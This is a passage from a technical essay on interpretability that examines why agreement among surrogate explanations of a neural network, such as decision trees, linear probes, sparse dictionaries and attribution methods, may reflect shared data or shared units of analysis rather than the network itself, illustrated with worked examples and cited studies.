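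Access to the network also weakens both of Harris's arguments. Unlike a model of an economy, which doesn't respond to the economy, a surrogate fitted to the network's outputs or activations responds to the network, which makes it more like a scale. Analysts can also test each surrogate on the inputs that the claim is about and drop the ones that fail, while the detective in Room A can't find out who the witness was. Schupbach's criterion becomes easier to use too, because if a rival explanation predicts that the agreement won't hold on certain inputs, analysts can produce those inputs and run the network on them.

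Kuorikoski and colleagues rely on a proof by Bovens and Hartmann that agreement between independent instruments raises confidence. Harris points out that the proof assumes unreliable instruments give random readings, so it doesn't cover an instrument that accurately measures the wrong thing. This warning applies fully to surrogates. If a tree and a linear model have both learned a correlation in the loan applications, they will keep agreeing as long as the analysts fit them on those applications.

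## Are trees, linear models and sparse dictionaries as different as they look?

If a tree and a linear model have learned the same correlation, they share an error that comes from their data. Surrogates can also share errors because of how they are built, and comparing them part by part helps to find those errors.

| | Decision tree | Linear model | Sparse dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on | Inputs and the network's predictions | Inputs and the network's scores, or activations and labels | Activations from one layer |
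| Expresses easily | Rules that combine several thresholds | Constant effects that add up | Activations made of a few directions |
| Expresses badly | Smooth slopes | Interactions between features | Activations that need many directions at once |
| Usual penalty | Number of tests | Size or number of weights | Number or total size of active latents |

All three methods share the assumption in the last row, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the loan network adds up forty small effects, each from a different feature. A tree with 15 tests can use at most 15 features, so it leaves out at least 25. A linear model with a strong penalty on its weights sets most of the small weights to zero. A dictionary with a strong sparsity penalty rebuilds each activation from a handful of latents. All three then support the claim that the network relies on a few things at a time, but they would do so for almost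 any network. Loosening each limit or penalty and checking whether the explanations stay short would test the claim.

### Thresholds on weighted sums

In a standard sparse autoencoder, the encoder computes latent $i$ from the activation vector $h$ as

$$z_i=\max(0,\;w_i\cdot h+b_i).$$

Each latent in a sparse dictionary is a weighted sum of the layer's activations plus a bias, with negative values set to zero. A linear probe on the same layer also computes $w\cdot h+b$ and predicts its label when the result is above zero. An encoder with 10,000 latents is therefore like 10,000 probes. Designs that keep only the $k$ largest latents make the cutoff depend on the other latents, but each latent still starts as a weighted sum. Even a tree's test, such as "income below 30,000", compares a weighted sum with a threshold, although all the weights except one are zero.

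A probe learns its direction from labels, while a sparse dictionary learns the directions of its latents by reconstructing activations. If a probe for low income and one of the latents have nearly the same direction, neither the labels nor the sparsity penalty alone can explain the match, so it is evidence that the direction matters in the layer.

However, both methods look for concepts that lie along a single direction. Take a layer with two activations, each either 1 or −1, and a concept that is present when they have the same sign. No weighted sum separates the two matching cases from the two mismatched ones, so the probe fails. A dictionary might have one latent for "both positive" and another for "both negative", and neither alone would match the concept. The analysts could conclude from both methods that the layer lacks the concept, even though a tree with three tests on the raw activations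 would find it exactly.

### Surrogates built on other surrogates

Researchers can also fit a tree or a probe on a dictionary's latents instead of on the raw activations. The result is easier to read because the splits have names such as "low income". But the tree can't use anything that the encoder discarded, and any mistake in the names carries over to its splits. If latent 4,117 is named "low income" but responds to short employment, a tree that splits on it will seem to confirm that the network uses income, and so will a linear model fitted on the same latents.

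If the analysts think there is a 30% chance that such a mistake has made every one of these surrogates support the claim, the ceiling of $1/s$ from the earlier calculation is about 3.3. Fitting more trees and probes on the latents can't raise it. The tree adds no evidence about what the latent means beyond what the dictionary already provides. But if the tree predicts the network's output well, it shows that the latents contain enough information to do so, which the dictionary's loss doesn't measure. To check the latent's name, the analysts need a surrogate that doesn't use the dictionary, such as a tree fitted to the application data.

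### Attribution as local approximation

Attribution methods give each input feature a number for its influence on one prediction. Some of them fit small models, while others use gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight popular methods all solve one problem:

$$g^*=\arg\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal Z}\,\ell(f,g,x_0,\xi).$$

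Here $f$ is the network and $x_0$ is the input to explain. The random variable $\xi$ changes the input slightly, and $\mathcal Z$ is the distribution of these changes, called the neighborhood. The method picks the simple model $g$ that is closest to the network over the neighborhood, as measured by the loss $\ell$. All eight methods use a linear $g$, but they differ in the neighborhood and in whether the loss compares outputs or gradients.

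| Change to the input | Methods | Result when the network is linear with weights $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| Add random noise | C-LIME, SmoothGrad, Vanilla Gradients | $w$ |
| Scale the whole input toward zero | Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | $w$ times the input |
| Set some features to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion | $w$ times the input |

Suppose the network computes $2x_1+x_2$ and the input is $x_1=1$, $x_2=10$. Three methods return $(2,1)$ and rank $x_1$ first, while the other five return $(2,10)$ and rank $x_2$ first. A vote would favor $x_2$, but only because more of the methods on the list multiply by the input. The five methods are right about how much each feature adds to the score compared with a value of zero, but their agreement is a false consensus if it is taken to show that increasing $x_2$ by one unit would raise the score the most.

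Han and colleagues found the same grouping when they applied seven of the methods to a neural network that predicts life expectancy from 20 features of a country. SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients gave explanations similar to each other but different from those of the other five methods, which were also similar to one another. When the researchers replaced the network with a linear regression, only SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients recovered the regression's weights.

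Different methods can also miss the same thing. Suppose a network computes $\sin(\pi x)$ and the input is $x=1$. The output is 0 at both $x=1$ and $x=0$, so setting the feature to 0 doesn't change it. LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion therefore all give the feature zero influence, although the slope at $x=1$ is $-\pi$. Integrated Gradients also gives zero, because it adds up the slopes between 0 and 1, which cancel. Integrated Gradients uses a different neighborhood and a different loss from the other three, so varying these choices doesn't guarantee different errors.

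Each of the eight methods fits a linear model, which cannot represent an interaction, so their failure to find one is no evidence that the network has none. But methods that share a formula can still make different mistakes. Han and colleagues use the formula to explain why the methods so often disagree, and they prove that an explanation which fits well in one neighborhood must fit badly in some other, unless the network itself belongs to the simple class. The formula is also broad enough to roughly describe TREPAN, if $\mathcal G$ is the set of small trees and the neighborhood covers all inputs. Whether two methods make the same errors depends on which parts of the formula they share.

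*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a single local explanation allows no conclusions about a complex network unless one assumes that the network is simple or that the explanation is stable nearby. Agreement from a second local method on the same loan applicant doesn't justify either assumption. Explaining many applicants and checking whether the explanations change smoothly between them would at least test for stability.

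### Removing features

A broader unification, *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), groups together all explanations that measure what happens when features are removed from a model. The shorter companion paper, *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020), counts 26 existing methods of this kind and describes each by how it removes features, which model behavior it examines, and how it summarizes each feature's effect.

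Two methods that differ only in how they summarize the network's outputs use the same outputs. Suppose the loan network outputs 1 if an applicant has a high income, a guarantor or both, and 0 otherwise. For an applicant with both, a method that removes one feature at a time finds no effect for either, because the remaining feature keeps the output at 1. The Shapley value, on which SHAP is based, averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, and it gives each feature one half.

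So the methods can disagree completely while using the same four outputs. Any error in those outputs would also affect both methods. Removing income usually means replacing it with a value such as zero or the average, and the network may respond oddly to a surgeon with no income. Both summaries would then be wrong. To check for this error, an analyst should change how the method removes features, because changing only the summary keeps the same doubtful outputs.

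These papers are about attribution methods, and neither shows that trees and dictionaries are the same. But the bank's analysts used removal too when they switched off a latent and watched the scores rise. If they also check the tree's result by blanking out income, both checks depend on how the network behaves when something is removed.

### A transcoder as a parameter decomposition

A transcoder is a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Instead of rebuilding a layer's activations, it takes the input to a layer or weight matrix and predicts the output, using only a few latents at a time. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead, which changes the unit of analysis, and splits a matrix $W$ into simple pieces. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, show that a transcoder can be rewritten in that form. A decomposition predicts the matrix's output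 for an input $x$ as

$$\hat y=\sum_c g_c\,(v_c\cdot x)\,u_c.$$

Piece $c$ reads the input along the direction $v_c$ and writes to the output along $u_c$. The gate $g_c$ is 1 when the piece is in use and 0 when it isn't. A transcoder fits this form if $v_c$ is a row of its encoder, $u_c$ is the matching decoder direction, and $g_c$ is 1 only when $v_c\cdot x$ is positive. The product $g_c(v_c\cdot x)$ is then the latent, and the sum is the transcoder's prediction, leaving aside constant terms. Each encoder row determines both when its piece is active and what the piece reads.

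The equation does not require the pieces to add up to the matrix, so they can predict every output perfectly and still give a wrong account of the weights. For example, when $W=1$, the output equals the input. One piece, with $v=1$ and $u=1$, could be active for positive inputs, and another, with $v=-1$ and $u=-1$, for negative inputs. Together they predict every output perfectly, but their products $uv$ are both 1 and add up to 2, twice the actual weight.

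Some parameter decompositions prevent this by penalizing any difference between $W$ and the sum of the pieces. Cao and colleagues tried adding that penalty to the rewritten transcoder and mostly got worse results. In one of their measures, the intruder test, a language model sees four text examples that activate one piece and one that activates another, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing scores 0.2. The table compares the rewritten transcoder with and without the penalty. It also includes ASPD, their own method, which learns the gate separately from the reading direction, and VPD, an earlier parameter decomposition that uses the penalty.

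| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Rewritten transcoder with the penalty | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The scores differ widely even though all four methods fit the same general equation and decomposed the same matrix in each model. The comparison with VPD comes from the developers of a rival method, and VPD's own developers had demonstrated it only on a four-layer model, so its low scores on the larger models need independent confirmation.

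The rewriting shows that a transcoder and a parameter decomposition may be less separate than their names suggest. The rewritten transcoder and ASPD both learn from the model's activations and minimize the error in predicting the matrix's output, so if they agree on what a piece does, that agreement isn't between independent analyses of activations and weights. A decomposition that has to add up to $W$ is also constrained by the weights themselves, so its agreement with a transcoder would be harder to explain by shared training.

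### Evidence that families differ

In Thackshanaramana's comparison of SHAP rankings, switching from a tree-based classifier to a linear one changed the explanations a great deal, which suggests that the two families really do differ. The average correlation was 0.676 between the rankings from two tree-based classifiers, but only 0.415 between those from a tree-based classifier and logistic regression, a linear model. The difference was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets.

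To predict from census data whether a person has a high income, XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, mostly relied on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression mostly relied on education, sex and age. For 199 of 200 people who received the same prediction from both models, the lists of the three most important features differed in at least one place. Someone checking for sex discrimination could reach opposite conclusions from the two models.

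A tree-based model and a linear one therefore don't agree automatically, so a shared ranking between them would be more surprising, and more informative, than one between two tree-based models. But the study has several limits that affect how far its results apply to surrogates.

The classifiers were separate models, so each explanation might be right about its own. But if two surrogates of the same network support contradictory claims about it, at least one of the claims is wrong.

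Nearly all the comparisons also used SHAP values, which the study computed with one algorithm for tree-based models and another for logistic regression. Thackshanaramana checked that random variation in the algorithms was small, but this doesn't rule out a systematic difference, for example in how each fills in missing features. A check with LIME on five datasets gave an average correlation of 0.658 between tree-based models and 0.580 between tree-based and linear ones, a gap of 0.078 compared with 0.261 in the main study. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's use of a linear approximation for every model, which partly removes the differences between families.

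In a controlled experiment on 20 datasets with fixed training data, retraining XGBoost with a different random seed gave rankings with a correlation of exactly 1.000, while the average correlation between XGBoost and logistic regression was 0.369. The new seed probably produced the same model again, because XGBoost's default settings involve no random sampling. The perfect correlation is therefore weak evidence for Thackshanaramana's conclusion that training noise explains none of the gap. A fairer baseline is the correlation of 0.71 to 0.73 between different boosting methods, or the roughly 0.6 between boosting and random forests, which average many trees grown separately.

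Neural networks don't fit the pattern neatly either. In a smaller comparison, linear models had an average correlation of 0.827 with each other, and tree-based models 0.717. Neural networks had only 0.552, not much higher than their correlation of 0.509 with models of the other two families.

According to the study's theorem, the gap between families persists even with unlimited data if the true relationship in the data contains at least one interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on another. If the effects only add together, there should be no gap. The data are broadly consistent with this. On a banknote dataset with four features and a nearly linear pattern, 12.3% of pairs had a correlation below 0.5, against 61.4% on a text dataset with 856 features. But Thackshanaramana doesn't derive how large the gap should be for interactions of a given strength, and the two datasets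 differ in many other ways. For surrogates, the theorem implies that switching from a tree to a linear model makes the most difference where the target network uses interactions.

### Three surrogates of one language model

A more direct test needs several surrogates of the same target. Freedman and Toni (2026) ran such a test in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, using language models that chose between two options. In one version, the options were drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability; in others, they were public policies or software. For each version and each of eight model settings, Freedman and Toni collected 4,800 choices to fit the surrogates and 1,200 to test them.

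Each of the three fitted surrogates, M0, M1 and M2, takes as input the difference $\Delta_j$ between the two options on attribute $j$, which ranges from −2 to 2.

- M0 is a logistic regression. Its log-odds for choosing option A are $\alpha+\sum_j\beta_j\Delta_j$, so a difference of two levels counts exactly twice as much as a difference of one.
- M1 also adds up the attributes but has separate weights for one-level and two-level differences.
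- M2 is a table with an entry for each combination of differences. It can represent interactions, and it fills in sparse entries with the help of M1.

If A won $k$ of the $n$ training choices with a given combination, and M1 predicts A with probability $p_0$, the entry in M2 is

$$p=\frac{k+\lambda p_0}{n+\lambda}.$$

Suppose A won 9 of 12 choices (75%), while M1 predicts 50%. With $\lambda=10$, the entry becomes $14/22$, or 64%. Freedman and Toni chose $\lambda$ by testing values from 0.5 to 100 on held-out parts of the training data.

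The three surrogates predicted new choices almost equally well, with accuracies of 80.39%, 80.45% and 80.56%. To compare their explanations, Freedman and Toni identified each choice's driver, the attribute that most strongly supports the option the surrogate predicts. M0 and M1 had the same driver in 95.8% of cases, M1 and M2 in 94.5%, and M0 and M2 in 92.5%. These figures include two control versions with an irrelevant attribute. For the drug choices, M0 and M2 had the same driver only 88.9% of the time, so surrogates with nearly equal accuracy can have different drivers for one choice in nine.

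Even this understates the disagreement, because some of the agreement was unavoidable. Every problem had at least one attribute favoring each option. When exactly one attribute favors each, surrogates that predict the same option and give each attribute the expected sign must have the same driver. If the ratings were drawn uniformly at random, this happens in 12 of the 50 possible patterns of advantages, or 24% of problems. Nearly all the disagreement on drugs would then be in the other 76% of problems, where M0 and M2 differed about one time in seven.

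The surrogates also had a lot in common:

- They learned from the same choices by the language model.
- They used the same attribute differences as inputs. If a language model gave extra weight to whichever attribute came first in the prompt, none of the three could represent that.
- The same rule identified the driver in each.
- Their forms overlap. M0 is the special case of M1 in which two-level differences count double, and M2 moves toward M1 as $\lambda$ grows.

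M2 is thus partly a surrogate built on another surrogate, so its agreement with M1 is weaker evidence than agreement with an independently fitted table would be. The comparison does show that M0's assumption of evenly spaced effects isn't needed for the main result, that choices are easier to predict than the reasons the language models give for them. It provides much less information about errors that come from the choice of attributes or the prompts.

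Freedman and Toni also tested M0's drivers on the language models directly. In 314 test cases from three settings, the attribute the language model named as most important differed from M0's driver. Removing M0's driver changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, while removing the attribute the language model named changed it in 36.0%. M0 was therefore better on average at identifying what the choice depended on. Running the same test on cases where M0 and M2 have different drivers would show which is closer to the language model, and whether M2's different drivers reflect real interactions or only noise in its smaller samples.

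## What if every surrogate was fitted on the same inputs?

The bank's analysts fitted their tree, linear model and dictionary on the same loan applications. That alone can lead all three surrogates to share an error, even if each is perfectly faithful. A network small enough to work through by hand shows how this happens.

### A worked example

The network has two inputs and computes

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+10\max(0,\;x_1-x_2-1).$$

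The network has two hidden neurons, with activations $h_1=x_1$ and $h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2-1)$, and its output is $h_1+10h_2$. In the data, $x_1$ is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and $x_2$ is half a unit above or below $x_1$, which gives eight possible inputs. Since $x_1-x_2$ is never more than 0.5, the second neuron stays at zero on all of them, and the output equals $x_1$.

Suppose we fit a surrogate from each family on these inputs.

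- The linear model gives $x_1$ a weight of 1 and $x_2$ a weight of 0. The two features are closely correlated, but not perfectly, so least squares has no other solution.
- A tree with four leaves tests whether $x_1$ is above 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and its leaves predict 0, 1, 2 and 3. A test on $x_2$ would separate two inputs with the same output, so no four-leaf tree that uses $x_2$ can be perfect.
- The dictionary has to rebuild the activations $(h_1,h_2)$, which are always $(x_1,0)$. One direction, $(1,0)$, is enough, with a latent equal to $h_1$.

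All three surrogates have zero error, and all three support the claim that $x_2$ plays no part in the network. On the input $x_1=3$, $x_2=0$, however, the second neuron has an activation of 2, so the network outputs 23. The linear model and the tree both predict 3. The dictionary reconstructs the activations $(3,2)$ as $(3,0)$, which also gives an output of 3.

Neither more data of the same kind nor a fourth surrogate would have exposed the error. The three surrogates would not change if we replaced the 10 in the formula with 1,000. They also would not change if we replaced it with 0, which would make it true that $x_2$ plays no part. Their agreement is therefore certain whether the claim is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement is not evidence for or against the claim.

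Changing the inputs helps. Let $x_2$ take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 independently of $x_1$, which gives sixteen combinations. The second neuron is active in three of them. The best linear model is now $2.5+3.5x_1-2.5x_2$, and it explains only 60% of the variance in the network's output. The poor fit shows that a linear model can't describe the network on these inputs, and the weight on $x_2$ contradicts the earlier claim.

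### Simplified transformers

Real networks are less extreme, but Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found errors of this kind in them. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on 200,000 sequences of nested brackets such as "([])[]", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a transformer has to find the most recent bracket that is still open.

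Transformers find earlier items through attention. Each position in the sequence computes two vectors, a query and a key. The better an earlier position's key matches the current position's query, the more weight the earlier position gets. These transformers had two layers with one attention head each. The first layer seemed to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the second used that depth to find the matching bracket.

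Friedman and colleagues made surrogates for a transformer by replacing its second layer's attention with simpler versions. One version used singular value decomposition to find the few directions along which the keys and queries vary most, and kept only those. Another grouped the keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with the center of its cluster. The directions and the centers both came from the same 1,000 training sequences. The third version, one-hot attention, gave all the weight to the position whose key best matched the query. This only changes the attention rule, so it needs no sequences to fit.

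The first two versions matched the original transformer well on sequences whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On these sequences, using singular value decomposition to cut the keys and queries from 32 dimensions to four almost never changed the prediction. On new patterns, the original remained nearly perfect, but both versions matched it less well. An analyst who relied on them would have underestimated how well the transformer handles new patterns.

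The two versions also made similar mistakes. On short sequences with new patterns, both tended to put the most weight on a position that was too early, usually by an even number of positions. Whether the depth is odd or even is a prominent feature of the keys and queries, and both versions preserved it but blurred the exact depth. Sequences with familiar patterns were shorter on average, which could have confused the comparison, but this analysis used only new patterns of at most 32 brackets.

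One-hot attention behaved differently. It drastically simplifies the model by discarding every attention weight but the largest, yet it stayed faithful on new patterns. It was less faithful on sequences nested more deeply than any in training. The original transformers were right on about 75% of those, and one-hot attention did slightly better, so it overstated their accuracy.

Singular value decomposition and clustering both make the transformer look worse on new inputs than it is. The two methods have little in common, since one produces continuous directions and the other a short list of cases, but both depend on the same 1,000 training sequences. One-hot attention also simplifies the transformer, but it doesn't depend on those sequences and doesn't have this effect. The shared sequences are therefore a more likely source of the error than simplification itself.

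The contrast is not fully controlled, because the first two versions also both alter the keys and queries, whereas one-hot attention alters the weights computed from them. A direct test would refit the first two on sequences that include new patterns and greater depths. Friedman and colleagues expected this to reduce the gap in some cases, because their plots suggested that the transformer encodes greater depths partly along directions that are missing from a decomposition fitted on shallow sequences. Those directions would be the counterpart of the second neuron in the worked example. But they also noted that a feature can matter for difficult inputs and still account for little of the variation in the keys and queries, so singular value decomposition could drop it even if the fitting data included such inputs.

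### From brackets to computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test with larger transformers that predict the next character of a computer program. They trained the transformers on Java functions, then used singular value decomposition to simplify one attention head at a time. The simplified transformers matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data. The difference was statistically significant at every level of simplification.

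It was largest where the prediction depends on something precise, such as closing a bracket or repeating a name from earlier in the function, and smaller for spaces and standard keywords. One head that stood out seemed to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. When Friedman and colleagues simplified this head, the prediction for repeated words stayed the same in 75% of cases on Java but in as few as 61% on the other languages.

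Some changes to the inputs had no such effect. Java functions with deeper nesting than the training data produced no visible gap, perhaps because code written by programmers contains other clues about which bracket comes next. In another task, where transformers turned short instructions into commands, the simplified versions stayed as faithful as before when a verb appeared in new combinations, and showed only a small gap when the sequences were longer than in training. Simplified versions seem to become less faithful when new inputs make the network rely on something it hardly used on the fitting inputs.

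### Networks that behave alike on familiar inputs

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 transformers to judge whether a sequence of brackets is valid. In the training data, every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so checking the counts gave the same answer as checking the nesting. All 270 transformers reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar data. On sequences such as "))((", where the counts match but the nesting is wrong, some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule.

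A small group of transformers did neither and classified sequences by the first bracket alone. They can't have used this rule on familiar data, where it gets half of the invalid sequences wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the transformers learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, these transformers contain a mechanism with no detectable effect on the training distribution, much like the silent second neuron.

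Surrogates fitted to the outputs on familiar sequences could hardly distinguish a transformer that counts brackets from one that checks their nesting, so agreement among any number of them would not show which rule a given transformer follows. The activations on those same sequences were more informative. Li and colleagues found that some transformers had attention heads that separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. Transformers with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unfamiliar sequences.

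So a surrogate that describes a network's interior can sometimes reveal more from the same inputs than one that describes only its outputs. Such a surrogate would not have helped in the worked example, because the second neuron's activation was zero throughout. Interventions on familiar inputs have limits too. Li and colleagues switched off attention heads and found that the effect on familiar sequences was only weakly correlated with the effect on unfamiliar ones. They also found that some of the heads that predicted the nesting rule worked against it.

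### Dictionaries and their data

A sparse dictionary also depends on its inputs because it has a fixed number of latents. Its loss is an average over the data, so a latent for a common pattern reduces the loss far more than a latent for a rare one. A concept that is important to the network but rare in the fitting data may get no latent of its own.

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 interim report, Kissane and colleagues fitted two dictionaries to the same layer of a small chatbot, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with identical settings and 32,768 latents each. They trained one on the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other on LmSys, a collection of chatbot conversations. On each kind of text, the dictionary trained on that kind explained more of the variance in the activations than the other did.

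| Dictionary fitted on | Variance explained on LmSys | Variance explained on the Pile |
|---|---|---|
| LmSys | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| The Pile | 75.4% | 80.8% |

The dictionaries differed more on one concept than they did on average. Earlier research had found a direction in chatbots' activations that controls whether they refuse a request. It is the average difference between the activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Kissane and colleagues tried to rebuild this direction from each dictionary. A single latent from the LmSys dictionary did better than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary. The closest latent in the Pile dictionary seemed to respond to any mention of harm, which makes sense because web text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains harmful instructions to a chatbot.

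They also fitted dictionaries to the base model the chatbot was made from. A dictionary fitted to the base model on conversations reconstructed the chatbot's refusal direction better than one fitted to the chatbot itself on web text. In this test the choice of data mattered more than the choice of network, which suggests that a dictionary doesn't describe the network alone.

The report covers one small model, with one dictionary for each combination of model and data. This is a weakness because dictionaries differ even when trained on the same data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random seed and found that two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared 30% of their features. Attributing a difference between dictionaries to the data therefore requires knowing how much they would differ from a change of seed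 alone.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) included such a baseline in *FaithfulSAE*. They proposed fitting a dictionary on text that the language model had generated, so that the data would match what the model had learned. They fitted dictionaries with two seeds on each kind of text and measured the share of latents that had a close match in the other dictionary. For Pythia 2.8B, the share was 29% with self-generated text and between 13% and 22% with three sets of instructions, a kind of text this model had not been trained on. But in nine out of ten comparisons across five other models, ordinary web text gave more stable dictionaries than self-generated text.

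Neither stability across seeds nor a good reconstruction score can show that the data were adequate. In the worked example, one-latent dictionaries would all find the same direction, whatever their seeds. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared dictionaries fitted on between 5 million and 500 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Reconstruction often came close to its final level with much less than the full data, while the latents were still changing from one dictionary to another. A random sample of text usually gave better reconstruction, while a deliberately varied one often gave latents that were easier to interpret.

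O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, argue against using one dictionary for everything. They fitted dictionaries on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. The medical dictionaries explained 15 to 20% more variance than general-purpose dictionaries for the same models, and they had latents for specific concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. Another team had trained the general-purpose dictionaries, so the data may not be the only reason for the difference.

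Even in a specialized dictionary, a latent that tracks a concept in one kind of text may fail in another. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* studied whether a question can be answered, a concept that takes many forms. Linear probes detected it better than dictionary latents did within one type of data, and the latents worked inconsistently on other types. If a probe and a latent agree about this concept on one set of questions, they may still disagree on another.

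Shared data is especially dangerous for claims that something is absent. Barez and colleagues argue that if researchers search a surrogate of a language model for mechanisms of deception and find none, they have only failed to find deception in the surrogate. The same caution applies to several surrogates fitted on text in which the model had no occasion to deceive anyone.

### A neuron that changes its meaning

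The inputs also matter when people name a neuron or a latent after what its most activating inputs have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this on BERT, an early language model, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The most activating Wikipedia sentences mostly described historical events and began with a date. Sentences from novels suggested a third interpretation, with characters pulling objects out of pockets and briefcases.

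Neuron 221 was not unusual. Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in each set of ten sentences without telling them how the sentences had been chosen. Both people found a pattern in 80% of the sets made up of the sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. People also found patterns just as often when the researchers chose sentences using random directions in the same layer instead of neurons.

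They explain this by how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, and each collection of text occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences farthest in some direction therefore tend to be close to each other, so they have something in common even if the direction itself means nothing. In another collection, the farthest sentences come from a different neighborhood and have something else in common. People also sometimes see patterns that aren't there.

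Some directions did keep their meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then counted how often each of 915 words occurred in each group. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the count steadily rose or fell across the groups in all four collections. By chance, this would happen for about 1.7% of pairs in a single collection, and very rarely in all four.

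The bank's analysts could misname latent 4,117 for a similar reason. If low income and short employment tend to occur together in their loan applications, the analysts could name the latent "low income" when it actually tracks short employment. A linear probe for low income fitted on the same applications could also pick up short employment. Its direction would then match the latent's and seem to confirm the wrong name.

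### Does only the deployed distribution matter?

Someone might object that the input $x_1=3$, $x_2=0$ never occurs. If the network only receives inputs like those in the data, then surrogates fitted on them describe everything the network will do, and its response to impossible inputs doesn't matter in practice.

This objection is right about the narrower claim that $x_2$ makes no difference on inputs like these. All three surrogates support that claim, but one perfect surrogate is enough to establish it, so the agreement of the other two adds nothing. The analysts can always check a surrogate on new applications from the same source. They need agreement for claims that go beyond the inputs they can check, and the objection doesn't apply to those claims.

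Many ordinary questions go beyond such inputs. A rejected applicant wants to know what would have changed the decision, and answering that involves changing one feature while keeping the others the same. In the worked example, the network's output is 3 at $x_1=3$, $x_2=2.5$, an input in the data. Lowering $x_2$ by one unit raises the output to 8, but all three surrogates still predict 3. *Faithful to What?* (2025) also warns against using a surrogate's high fidelity to judge a network's robustness.

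The objection also assumes that people know the deployed distribution. The bank has only its past applications, and a new product or a recession could bring in a different kind of applicant. If one application in a hundred were like the input $x_1=3$, $x_2=0$, the surrogates would still match the network on 99% of applications but be wrong by 20 on the rest. Researchers also often choose inputs for convenience. Friedman and colleagues give an example from neuroscience, where experimenters long studied the retina with simple bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, and nobody could have discovered this with bars and grids, however many methods of analysis agreed.

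The objection gives a good reason to fit surrogates on inputs close to those the network will receive, as O'Neill and colleagues did for medicine. But testing them also requires other inputs. *Position* (2026), a paper on how the study of training can improve interpretability, recommends changing the inputs so that the proposed mechanism should still work while rival explanations fail. The input $x_1=3$, $x_2=0$ does this for the small network. If the output depended on $x_1$ alone, it would still be 3.

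## What if every surrogate describes the network in the same units?

Varying the inputs does not correct an error caused by the features a surrogate uses. Suppose the loan network computes the ratio of debt to income and bases its score on that alone. A tree over the application form approximates the ratio with many separate tests on debt and on income, while a linear model gives debt a negative weight and income a positive one. Both suggest that the network treats debt and income as separate factors, and neither can express the actual rule because the ratio isn't on the form.

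Every unit of analysis has limits of this kind.

| Unit of analysis | A statement it allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Input features | Lower income lowers the score | The steps inside the network |
| Neurons | Neuron 12 is active for low incomes | Concepts spread over many neurons |
| Directions in a layer | This weighted sum of activations tracks income | Structures that need several directions at once |
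| Weights | This part of the matrix passes income on to the next layer | Which inputs occur, and how often |

### Seven days on a circle

Consider a network that answers questions such as "what day is two days after Monday?" One of its layers has two activations. The network numbers the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday and stores day $d$ as the point

$$h_d=\big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi d}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi d}{7}\big).$$

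The seven points lie on a circle, 51.4° apart. To move $n$ days ahead, the network turns the point by $n$ sevenths of a full circle:

$$h_{d+n}=R^n h_d,\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{2\pi}{7}&-\sin\frac{2\pi}{7}\\[2pt] \sin\frac{2\pi}{7}&\cos\frac{2\pi}{7}\end{pmatrix}.$$

It then answers with the day whose point is closest. This single rule covers all 49 combinations of a day and a shift of one to seven days.

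Now fit three surrogates to the layer.

- Seven linear probes, one for each day. The probe for Tuesday takes the dot product of the activations with Tuesday's point. The result is 1 on Tuesday and at most 0.62 on any other day, so a threshold of 0.8 is always right.
- A tree with seven leaves. Three tests on the first activation separate Monday, the pair Tuesday and Sunday, the pair Wednesday and Saturday, and the pair Thursday and Friday. One test on the second activation then splits each pair.
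- A dictionary with seven directions that keeps only its largest latent. Each direction points at one day and rebuilds that day's activations exactly.

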